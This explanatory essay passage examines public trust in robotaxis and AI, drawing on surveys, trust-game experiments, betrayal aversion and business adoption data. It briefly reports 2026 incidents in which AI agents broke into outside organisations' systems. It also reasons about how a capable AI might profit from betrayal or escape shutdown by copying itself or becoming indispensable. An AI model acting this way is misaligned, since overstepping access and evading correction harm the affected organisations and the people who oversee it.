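The rise in 2018 followed several well-publicised crashes, including one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Fear did not rise after Cruise's collapse, and was slightly lower in early 2024 than a year before. The biggest jump, from 55% to 68%, came before the Cruise crash. Each survey covers only about 1,000 drivers, so changes of four or five points may be partly chance. According to AAA, only 13% of drivers in 2025 said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% the year before.

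Other surveys find that people understand driverless cars better than they used to but don't like them more. In *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, Pavlov reports on a 2026 survey by the consumer-research firm J.D. Power. In it, 58% of Americans could say what full automation means, up from 43% two years earlier, but confidence in it had not changed. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that people grew more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways over those years but less comfortable with robotaxis. People therefore don't reject all driverless vehicles. Trains run on tracks that pedestrians mostly can't enter, and few passengers ever saw the driver.

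Most of the people in these surveys have never been in a driverless car, and the few who have are much more comfortable with riding in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had already done so, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, a survey of 8,567 adults, found that 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden.

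It doesn't follow that riding made them comfortable, because frightened people seldom order a robotaxi. Batur and Pendyala's figures show how much of the gap this could explain. About 7% of Americans have ridden, so a typical group of 1,000 adults would look like this:

| | Comfortable | Not comfortable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Have not ridden | 195 | 735 | 930 |
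| Total | 245 | 755 | 1,000 |

About 20% of the people who are comfortable with driverless cars have ridden in one (50 of 245), compared with 2.6% of the others (20 of 755). The survey would give these results even if a ride never changed anybody's mind, as long as comfortable people were about eight times as likely to try one. That is quite possible, since adults aged 25 to 44 are more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 65, and younger people are also more comfortable with the idea to begin with.

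There is better evidence that riding in a driverless car changes minds. Marketplace reports that in a survey by the market-research firm Cox Automotive, 83% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi said they thought better of driverless cars afterwards. They may have misremembered their earlier views, and they had all been willing to try one, but such a lopsided result is unlikely to be an accident. According to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, 18% of Cox's sample had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's figure, so the sample probably contained more people who like new technology.

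The most useful comparison would follow a whole city, including people who never ride in driverless cars, and San Francisco comes closest. GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for robotaxis among the city's voters rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Cruise's crash and withdrawal happened between the two polls. By the second poll, residents had walked, cycled and driven around Waymo's cars for years, and most had presumably seen that the cars usually stop for people. San Francisco is rich and has many technology workers, so other cities may not follow, but it was just as rich in 2023, when most voters did not support the cars.

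So the general fear of driverless cars probably fades where people can see them working every day, but people still want someone to control them. Three-quarters of the Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and the same share thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in driverless cars were just as likely to want these things as people who hadn't. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which reports a poll for the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, found that 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would deal with their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements and may have worded its questions to encourage these answers, but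 they fit those of the larger survey.

A better safety record also won't satisfy people who object for other reasons. A taxi driver could accept Waymo's crash figures and still have good reason to oppose its cars, because they threaten the driver's job. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 Americans, about 85% of whom expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs. People with more education and income were more willing to ride in the cars but also more likely to expect such harms.

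Driverless cars will face a harder test in Britain than in San Francisco. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of those polled, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. They also have less to gain in safety, because their roads are already about four times safer per person than American ones. A car that matched the average American driver might well make British roads more dangerous, so it would be reasonable for Britons to demand that it do much better.

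## Why do people rely on strangers who could harm them?

Anyone who crosses a road in traffic relies on strangers to brake. People also rely on surgeons, pilots and cooks who prepare their food out of sight. Any of these strangers could kill them, through carelessness or on purpose.

A few of the strangers people rely on have killed deliberately. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, according to the public inquiry into his crimes. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. People still went on seeing doctors and flying. This was sensible, since avoiding doctors is much more dangerous than accepting the tiny chance of being treated by someone like Shipman. In response to these killings, Britain began requiring doctors to show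 regularly that they are still fit to practise, and the European aviation regulator recommended that at least two people stay in the cockpit throughout a flight.

### How many people trust strangers?

Trust in other people varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) reports a survey of 25 countries in which 83% of Swedes, 55% of Americans and only 14% of Turks said that most people can be trusted. The median was 59% in the 16 high-income countries and 27% in the nine middle-income ones.

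In 2018, 52% of Americans said most people can be trusted, and that share has hardly changed since, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). In Indonesia, the share rose from 41% to 53% in a single year. Indonesians can't have become that much more honest so quickly, so some of the rise must reflect the national mood or chance differences in who was surveyed.

The wording of the question probably matters too. The World Values Survey gives a different alternative to trusting most people: "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Our World in Data (2024) reports that over 60% in the Nordic countries chose trust, but only about 26% in France and Italy and as few as 5% in Colombia and Peru. Pew's figure for France is 44%. The surveys differ in other ways, but someone who thinks most people are honest may still be careful, because a single thief could empty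 her bank account.

Another Pew Research Center table, *Views of other people and views about political reform*, supports this reading. It lists general trust alongside the share of people who consider their fellow citizens' morality and ethics good.

| Country | Most people can be trusted | Fellow citizens' morality is good |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 14% | 51% |
| Kenya | 20% | 72% |
| South Africa | 27% | 63% |
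| Argentina | 28% | 70% |
| India | 38% | 88% |
| Italy | 43% | 59% |
| France | 44% | 55% |

Kenyans rate their compatriots' morals more highly than the French rate theirs, but are less than half as likely to say that most people can be trusted. Perhaps Kenyans expect to lose more if they misjudge a stranger, or to get less help from the police and courts.

People in Turkey still take taxis, eat in restaurants and have operations, so daily life doesn't require much trust in people generally. A patient in Istanbul can believe that most people would cheat her and still rely on a surgeon, because the surgeon is licensed and supervised by a hospital.

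### What do strangers do when trusted?

Economists study trust with a game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). A sender gets $10 and can pass any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the stranger decides how much to give back. A selfish stranger would keep everything, so a sender who expects selfishness should send nothing.

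In fact, people typically send about half, as *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) notes. Berg's 32 senders passed on $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so their trust didn't quite pay. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin pooled 162 versions of the game, with more than 23,000 players, in *Trust Games* (2011). Senders again passed on about half of their money, and the strangers returned about 37% of what they had available. When the experimenter triples the money, that works out at

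3 × 0.37 ≈ $1.11

for every dollar sent. Trusting a stranger is therefore close to an even bet on average, and many senders lose.

In *Trust at Zero Acquaintance* (2014), David Dunning and colleagues argued that people often trust a stranger with money because they feel they ought to show respect, and refusing to send it would imply that the stranger is dishonest. Expected profit may therefore not be their main reason. People may feel no such duty to a machine, in which case they would have one less reason to trust it.

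The stakes in these games are small, and the players know that researchers are watching. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues studied people who did not know they were being watched. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, theatres, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. Each clear plastic wallet held a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Nearly all held a key, and some held about $13 in local money. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner.

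Employees reported 40% of the wallets that held no money and 51% of those that held some. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94. Employees there reported 72% of these, compared with 61% of wallets with the smaller sum and 46% of those with no money. Leaving out the key, which was valuable only to the owner, made employees in those three countries less likely to report the wallet. They seem to have cared about a stranger's loss and about not feeling like thieves.

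The differences between countries are less reliable, because an employee can be honest without sending an email. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, which had one of the lowest email rates, for *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023) and found that staff who hadn't emailed had often kept the wallet safe for its owner.

### Why is betrayal worse than bad luck?

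A sender in the trust game may hesitate because she dislikes risk or because she particularly dislikes being cheated. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) separated the two motives in *Trust, risk and betrayal*. Their participants could take a guaranteed $10 or choose a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. Chance decided the outcome for some, while for others it was decided by another participant, who would earn $15 by being fair or $22 by being selfish.

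Participants didn't know the odds. They had to state the lowest probability of getting the $15 at which they would gamble, and they played only if the true probability was at least that high. They had no reason to exaggerate, because their answers couldn't change the odds. The lowest acceptable probability depends on how much a person values the certain, good and bad outcomes:

lowest acceptable probability = (certain − bad) ÷ (good − bad)

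Someone who cares only about the average amount of money would ask for the probability of the better payoff to be at least (10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8), or about 0.29. When chance decided, participants asked for 0.37 on average if nobody else was involved and 0.32 if the outcome also determined another person's pay. When the other person decided, participants asked for 0.54.

The formula also gives a rough dollar estimate of how much betrayal hurts. If the other outcomes are worth their face value, a person who asks for a probability of 0.54 must value the bad outcome at about $4.10, even though it pays $8. A person who asks for 0.32 must value it at about $7.60. By these averages, being betrayed hurt about as much as losing another $3.50. Only nine of the 31 people in the deciding role were fair, so most participants who asked for a high probability avoided a gamble that was worth almost exactly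 the certain $10.

*Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found generally the same pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Other researchers suspected that part of the pattern came from an ordinary dislike of losses. *What you don't know won't hurt you* therefore kept the chance of betrayal the same and varied whether people could find out about it. The prospect of finding out still made a substantial difference.

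Not everyone is averse to betrayal, though. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) asked each of 56 students what odds they would need to rely on a person and to rely on chance. About 45% demanded better odds from the person, 23% demanded the same odds from both, and 32% demanded better odds from chance. The average gap was only 4.1 percentage points, compared with 22 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's groups. All the students had played trust games before, which may have made them less averse to betrayal.

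### Can an airbag betray someone?

People seem to resent the risk of being killed by an airbag, even though an airbag has no intentions. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2003), Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, a driver of Car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. A driver of Car B had a 1% chance of dying from the impact, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the force of the airbag. More than two-thirds of participants chose Car A.

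| Deaths in 1,000,000 serious crashes | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| From the impact | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| From the airbag | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 20,000 | 10,100 |

Choosing Car A avoids 100 deaths from the airbag at the cost of 10,000 more from the impact. The choice makes sense only for someone who thinks it at least 100 times as bad to die from the airbag as from the crash, because

2% = 1% + (100 × 0.01%).

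When the researchers offered participants a plain choice between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, the participants picked the lower one, so they could do the arithmetic.

Koehler and Gershoff defended the preference in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005) against the view that punishing betrayal is a useful rule that people wrongly apply to products. Anger at a babysitter who hurts a child may protect other children, because babysitters who expect that anger have more reason to be careful. Refusing to buy an airbag could also push manufacturers to make a better one. But a driver who refuses one in protest doubles her own risk of dying in a serious crash, which is a very large increase in risk for a small influence on car makers.

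The effect depends on how the device fails and who makes the choice. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reported five more experiments. People were more willing to take the safer car if the extra deaths came from the airbag failing to open, or if they saw the risks drawn as graphs. According to Time's account of the experiments, people also picked the safer car more often when choosing for someone else.

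AI could produce the same conflict in a hospital. Suppose a system prevents 100 deaths from wrong prescriptions for every death it causes by changing a correct one. Hospital managers, who choose for others, might gladly adopt it, while many patients would refuse it for themselves. If the managers don't ask them, these patients will depend on the system without having agreed to it.

These were imaginary purchases, and real car buyers seldom face such a choice. American law has required front airbags in new cars since the 1998 model year, so the fact that nearly everyone drives with them doesn't show that people got over their aversion.

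### What keeps strangers from doing harm?

A dislike of betrayal can make people more trustworthy. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) reports that groups that included betrayal-averse people achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without betrayal aversion. Aimone and colleagues explain that people cheat more readily when they know the victim will never feel betrayed. Most people don't want to cause that hurt. An AI system would hold back from cheating for the same reason only if its training had given it something like this reluctance.

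People can also predict one another because they want many of the same things. A pilot wants to get home as much as her passengers do, and if she crashes she will probably die with them. A surgeon doesn't share the patient's danger, but she knows what pain is and would usually be horrified to cause a death. The Germanwings co-pilot was so dangerous because he had lost the wish to live that passengers usually rely on. A program that flies a plane loses nothing in a crash, especially if copies of it are running elsewhere.

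AI systems trained on human writing may still behave in familiar ways. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) had language models play the trust game. In a single round, the models sent about half of their points, as people did, but returned 23% to 32%, compared with 17% for people. The models had no use for the points, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act with something they had been trained to pursue. They also differed more from people when the game lasted several rounds.

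Repeated dealings give even selfish people a reason to behave. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, the person who decides earns $15 by being fair, $22 by betraying the other player, and $10 if the other player doesn't gamble. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *q* of another, and that nobody trusts her again after a betrayal. Fairness then pays if

15 ÷ (1 − *q*) ≥ 22 + 10*q* ÷ (1 − *q*),

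which means that *q* must be at least 7/12, or about 58%. If she could gain $100 from one betrayal, *q* would have to be at least 94%. And if the betrayal made her so rich or powerful that she no longer needed anyone's trust, no chance of future business would be enough to restrain her.

The same calculation applies to an AI system that pursues goals over time. Repeated dealings would restrain it as long as it gained more from people's continued cooperation than from taking what it wanted. As it became more capable, the gain from a single betrayal might grow to exceed the gain from cooperation. A system that doesn't plan ahead would not respond to future rewards, but the company selling it would, because the company wants its customers to come back.

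Reputation also helps people rely on strangers they will meet only once. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and colleagues found that buyers paid about 8% more for vintage postcards from an established seller than for cards the same seller listed under new names. Reputation could work better for AI than for people in one respect, because thousands of identical copies build up a record much faster than one surgeon can. But an update may change a system's behaviour without changing its name, and a good record in small tasks doesn't show what the system would do when the stakes are high. Human reputations can mislead too. The doctor Harold Shipman had a good reputation, and was liked by many of his patients, during the years he was murdering others.

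Punishment matters most when goodwill isn't enough. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), gave people money that they could keep or put into a fund for the whole group. Contributions fell when players couldn't punish one another, and rose when they could pay to fine those who gave little. Courts punish people on a larger scale, and the victim doesn't have to be strong enough to punish anyone herself.

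Since imprisoning a program would serve no purpose, a judge can instead order the company to pay damages, and its engineers can retrain the program or turn it off. These measures may be enough for a prescription checker, which can't prevent them. They would be less reliable for a system that could copy itself elsewhere, because turning it off wouldn't stop the copies. They would also be less reliable for a system that a hospital couldn't run without, because turning it off would seriously disrupt the hospital.

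Punishment among people also depends on a rough equality of power. Thomas Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plan or with help from others. Nobody is therefore strong enough to ignore everyone else. Some people, such as dictators with loyal armies, come close, and their subjects often rely on them without trusting them. An AI system that people could no longer overrule would be more like a dictator than a surgeon in this respect, even if it had treated everyone well so far.

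### Do people treat AI as they treat people?

Handing a task to an AI agent has much the same structure as the trust game, according to *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026). Someone risks money or time on the agent's recommendation and may lose it if the agent fails, makes something up or misleads her. The paper calls all three betrayal, although Ryan would call most of them disappointment.

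Early experiments gave conflicting answers about whether people would rather rely on a person or a program. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people develop algorithm aversion after they see a program make mistakes. This aversion also makes people wary of driverless cars. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight if they think it came from an algorithm. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found more aversion for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026).

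These results may be consistent if people start with high expectations of computers and then judge their errors harshly. In a 2016 experiment at the University of Wisconsin, students forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms with help from either a computer or a human specialist. When both advisers began to make bad predictions, the students gave up on the computer much faster than on the specialist (Maxwell, 2018, in *Robots are the future, and we don't trust them*). The students may have been right to treat the errors differently, because a faulty program keeps making the same mistake until someone fixes it, while a tired specialist can recover by the next day.

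*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that experts in a field are often more averse to algorithms than other people are. But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) cites research in which people trusted algorithms more if they could adjust the output slightly or had an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

When money is at stake, people may trust a machine about as much as a person. In *Trust in Humans and Robots* (2020), Eric Schniter, Timothy Shields and Daniel Sznycer programmed robots to return money as earlier human players had done. People invested similar amounts in robots and in humans but felt differently about the outcome. Their feelings depended partly on whether the robot's decision also affected another person.

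People treat machines less fairly than they treat other people, even when they trust both about equally. In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play games in which both sides do well if they cooperate but one can gain by exploiting the other. Participants expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, yet they cooperated less with the AI and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Much human cooperation depends on returning favours, so a driver who would let another person merge might happily cut off a driverless car that she knows will brake.

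In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies Across Countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues found that Americans exploited artificial agents more than they exploited people, while participants in Japan treated the two about equally. Japanese participants also felt guiltier about exploiting a machine than Americans did.

How human an AI seems may also matter. *When Trust Collides* (2025) had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other, and asked them to compare a language model with an AI that follows fixed rules. Of the participants, 83.3% condemned a betrayal by the language model more strongly, and 86.7% were more likely to reward or punish it. The researchers suggest that fluent language makes a betrayal seem deliberate. The percentages would fit a sample of only 30 people, so the result needs repeating. It also compares two kinds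 of AI, not AI with humans. If the result is replicated, people might demand better odds from a chatty assistant than from a plain program with the same record, much as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants demanded better odds from a person than from chance.

Outside the laboratory, patients seldom choose between a human and an AI. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* notes that a clinician still makes the final decision in most medical uses of AI. The patient relies on the doctor to know when the system is wrong, and the doctor can be sued or lose her licence if she is careless. But a doctor who has used the system for years may gradually check it less, and the patient can't easily tell whether this has happened.

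## How do people's use of AI and their trust in it compare?

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. On Ryan's account, these findings are consistent because people can rely on things they don't trust. But their reasons for using AI matter to the argument from comparison, because someone who uses it only for trivial questions, or because her employer requires it, hasn't shown that she would accept depending on it.

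### What do people use AI for?

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI (2025), and 900 million by late February 2026. CTV News reports that by August the company claimed more than a billion "active users", which may be a looser measure than weekly use.

For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for Pew Research Center in February 2026. They found that 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. About 24% used them every day.

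| Use of chatbots | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Tasks at work | 38% of those with jobs |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| News | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

About two in five chatbot users ask for medical advice (20 ÷ 49), and one in five ask for emotional support (10 ÷ 49). More adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results (60%) than use chatbots (49%), though many probably never decided to use AI for this.

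Estimates of how many people use AI at work vary, and estimates for businesses vary even more. In the 47-country survey, 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work and a third used it at least weekly, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms used AI, according to Inc. Russia. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 56.8% of businesses that use the company Ramp for cards and bills paid for AI in October. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly.

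*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that these figures measure different things. McKinsey counts any organisation that uses AI in even one part of its business, and 36% of its respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp counts payments, and many of its customers are technology firms. The Census figure is probably the most accurate for ordinary American firms, although a manager answering the survey may not know what her staff use.

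Far fewer people use AI agents than chatbots. Agents can take actions, such as editing files or running programs, instead of only answering questions. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, the company's coding agent, Codex, had just over 2 million.

Those who do use agents often give them a lot of freedom. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined records from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent normally asks before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can let it go ahead without asking. New users did so in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching it. But most of these people write software and can usually undo a bad edit, so their choices are weak evidence of how many people would let an agent move money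 out of their bank accounts.

### How many people trust it?

Gillespie and her colleagues questioned more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, before today's best models were released. As The New Times reports, 83% of people expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, but 70% thought it needed regulation. People in emerging economies trusted AI the most. Australians were the most doubtful, with only 30% believing that its benefits outweighed its risks. About half of people said they didn't understand AI or when and how it is used, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, so many may not have been sure what they were judging.

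In the United States, use of AI has risen quickly while trust in it has not. The first three rows of the table come from Quinnipiac University polls described in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The other rows come from Pew. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) gives the level of concern in 2025, and Pew Research Center gives the level in 2026.

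| American adults who | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for research | 37% (April 2025) | 51% (March) |
| Trust information from AI most of the time or almost always | about 21% (April 2025) | 21% (March) |
| Think AI does more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June) |
| Have little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (February) |
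| Have little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% (2024) | 67% (February) |

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited was only 37% in 2021, so most of the rise had happened by 2025.

Quinnipiac's question about information concerns performance trust, meaning whether AI gets things right. Its poll also touched on moral trust. Only 5% of Americans thought that organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI, and 47% said they were not. Ryan and Al both want people to direct their trust at those who develop and use AI, but most Americans lack that trust.

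### Why do people use something they don't trust?

People may use AI mostly where mistakes don't matter much. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses little if the answer is bad. People can also check many answers themselves, and for those it is enough to trust AI "sometimes", as most Americans do. Consistent with this, more people use chatbots to search for information than to seek medical advice or emotional support.

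A low figure for medical use of AI doesn't show that people avoid it when the stakes are high, because many people have no medical question to ask. To find out, a survey would have to ask people who had recently needed medical advice where they got it. Surveys also seldom record what people do with the advice. One person may ask what a blood test measures, while another asks whether to stop taking her heart medicine.

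Other survey answers count against this explanation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 64% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in education, but they were almost evenly split on healthcare, where 45% expected harm and 43% benefit. So people don't seem to object most strongly to AI where a mistake is most likely to kill someone. In the 47-country study, 66% said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. People who don't check the output can't be sure those mistakes were small.

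Some people have little choice about using AI. An employer can build it into the software that staff use all day, and a worker who refuses to use it may look slow beside her colleagues. In the Quinnipiac poll, 49% of white-collar employees used AI at work, compared with 18% of blue-collar employees. Pressure at work could explain this gap, but AI may also be more useful in offices.

Employers don't seem to be forcing most of this use. Almost half of the employees in the Melbourne study admitted to using AI inappropriately at work, which few employers would have asked them to do. Younger employees are usually less able to refuse an instruction, yet only 21% of employed Americans born between 1997 and 2008 used AI at work, compared with 39% of those in Generation X. This comparison isn't decisive, because the two groups may have different kinds of jobs. Most of the uses in Pew's survey also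 have nothing to do with an employer.

People have less choice about how other people's use of AI affects them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, worries that driverless trucks will take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Avoiding chatbots himself would not make his job safer.

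San Francisco's voters seem to have started using driverless taxis warily and come to trust them, but American trends so far don't suggest that the same is happening with AI. Between the two Quinnipiac polls, the share of people using AI for research rose by 14 percentage points, while trust stayed the same. If all the new users had come to trust AI and nobody else had changed their mind, trust would also have risen by 14 points. If only a quarter had, it would have risen by 3.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in polls with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Using AI could therefore have a small effect on trust, but not a large one unless something else was reducing trust at the same time.

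Age differences don't suggest that people who use AI more trust it more, either. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. But young people also have more of their careers ahead of them, and Quinnipiac found that they were the most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. They can come to trust a chatbot's answers more and still fear losing work to it.

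Claude Code's users allowed it more freedom as they gained experience. Some of them probably learned when they could safely leave it alone. But people who distrusted the agent had presumably stopped using it, so, as with robotaxi passengers, the experienced users may have been more trusting to begin with. Trust can also cause use instead of resulting from it. When OpenAI announced its billion users, it said that people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it.

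Researchers could separate the two by giving a random half of a group free access to a chatbot and asking everyone about trust several months later. Without such an experiment, the best-supported explanation is that people use AI because it is convenient and they can often check or ignore what it tells them, and that some also use it because their work or search engine puts it in front of them.

### Did the breaches of 2026 change use or opinion?

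In July 2026, news emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. If distrust affects use, some customers should have left after these incidents. Ramp's figures cover businesses' use of AI before and after them.

| Share of Ramp's business customers paying for | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
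| Anthropic | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| Any AI product | – | 54.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.8% |

Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) gives the June figures, and its *Cracks in the AI thesis* gives July's figures for the two companies. The August figures, and July's figure for any AI product, are calculated from the monthly changes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. Ramp revises its data slightly from month to month, so differences of a tenth of a point are not meaningful.

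Neither company lost a noticeable share of customers. Anthropic's growth almost stopped in August and September, which could reflect a brief loss of confidence. But OpenAI gained more than a point in September, even though its agents had been involved too. The slowdown may have been seasonal, since overall growth had also stalled between August and October 2025, as Inc. Russia points out. Kharazian also suggested in October that the market was running out of new customers.

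Among the top 1% of businesses by spending, the typical firm's AI spending per employee fell from $9,873 in July to about $8,600 in August, then rose to $10,200 by October. Kharazian attributed the fall mainly to lower prices, and the amount of text that businesses processed with AI kept growing. SpaceXAI gained customers fastest in October, partly because of a popular agent, so businesses hadn't turned against agents in general.

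These figures show only whether a business paid. A firm may have kept its subscription but stopped letting agents access its customer records, and Ramp's data would not show the change. The figures also can't show how quickly the market would have grown without the incidents.

The effect on public opinion is harder to judge. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults said it was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It would be natural to conclude that the breaches changed nothing, but the two polls gave people different choices. Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did. If we leave them out, the share saying "too quickly" in February becomes

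63 ÷ (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%.

The same calculation for September gives about 65%, because almost everyone in that poll picked one of the three speeds. The polls show either no change or a fall of ten points, depending on how we compare them, so we can't tell from them what effect the breaches had.

A proper comparison would repeat the same question. A Pew survey from 22 to 28 June 2026, weeks before the news broke, would be a good baseline. It found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. But even if that share rose, it would be hard to attribute the rise to the breaches alone, because Americans were also hearing about job losses, data centres and calls from AI companies to slow down.

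### Do people already depend on AI?

Most people's use of AI doesn't yet amount to dependence. About half of American adults don't use chatbots at all, and half of chatbot users turn to them less than once a day. Only 4% of adults use them almost constantly. Even a daily user might lose little by going back to an ordinary search engine.

Most businesses also seem to use AI lightly. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee in October, and 1% of businesses provided 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic got from these customers. Low spending doesn't prove that a firm could easily stop, since cheap things such as email can be essential. But many firms could at least manage without a particular supplier. If 40.6% of businesses pay OpenAI, 44.8% pay Anthropic and only 56.8% pay for any AI at all, the share paying both must be at least

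40.6% + 44.8% − 56.8% = 28.6%,

or half of all the businesses that pay for AI. Ramp also reports that firms are finding it easier to switch between models and that their contracts are not very restrictive. A firm that can change suppliers in a week may still be unable to give up AI, just as a commuter can replace her car with another make but can't do without one.

The best evidence comes from people who suddenly lose access. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month after the country's data-protection authority acted against it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. At the same time, Italians made more use of tools for getting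 around internet restrictions. Some programmers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT, so the quick recovery doesn't show that they could manage without it. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had reorganised their work around it.

Some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they thought of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so the loss could still have been serious for many people.

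People can also come to depend on AI by losing skills, or by never learning them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey for *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. The chatbots were assigned at random, so we can be fairly confident that they caused the difference. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided the harm, so the way a system helps people affects how dependent on it they become.

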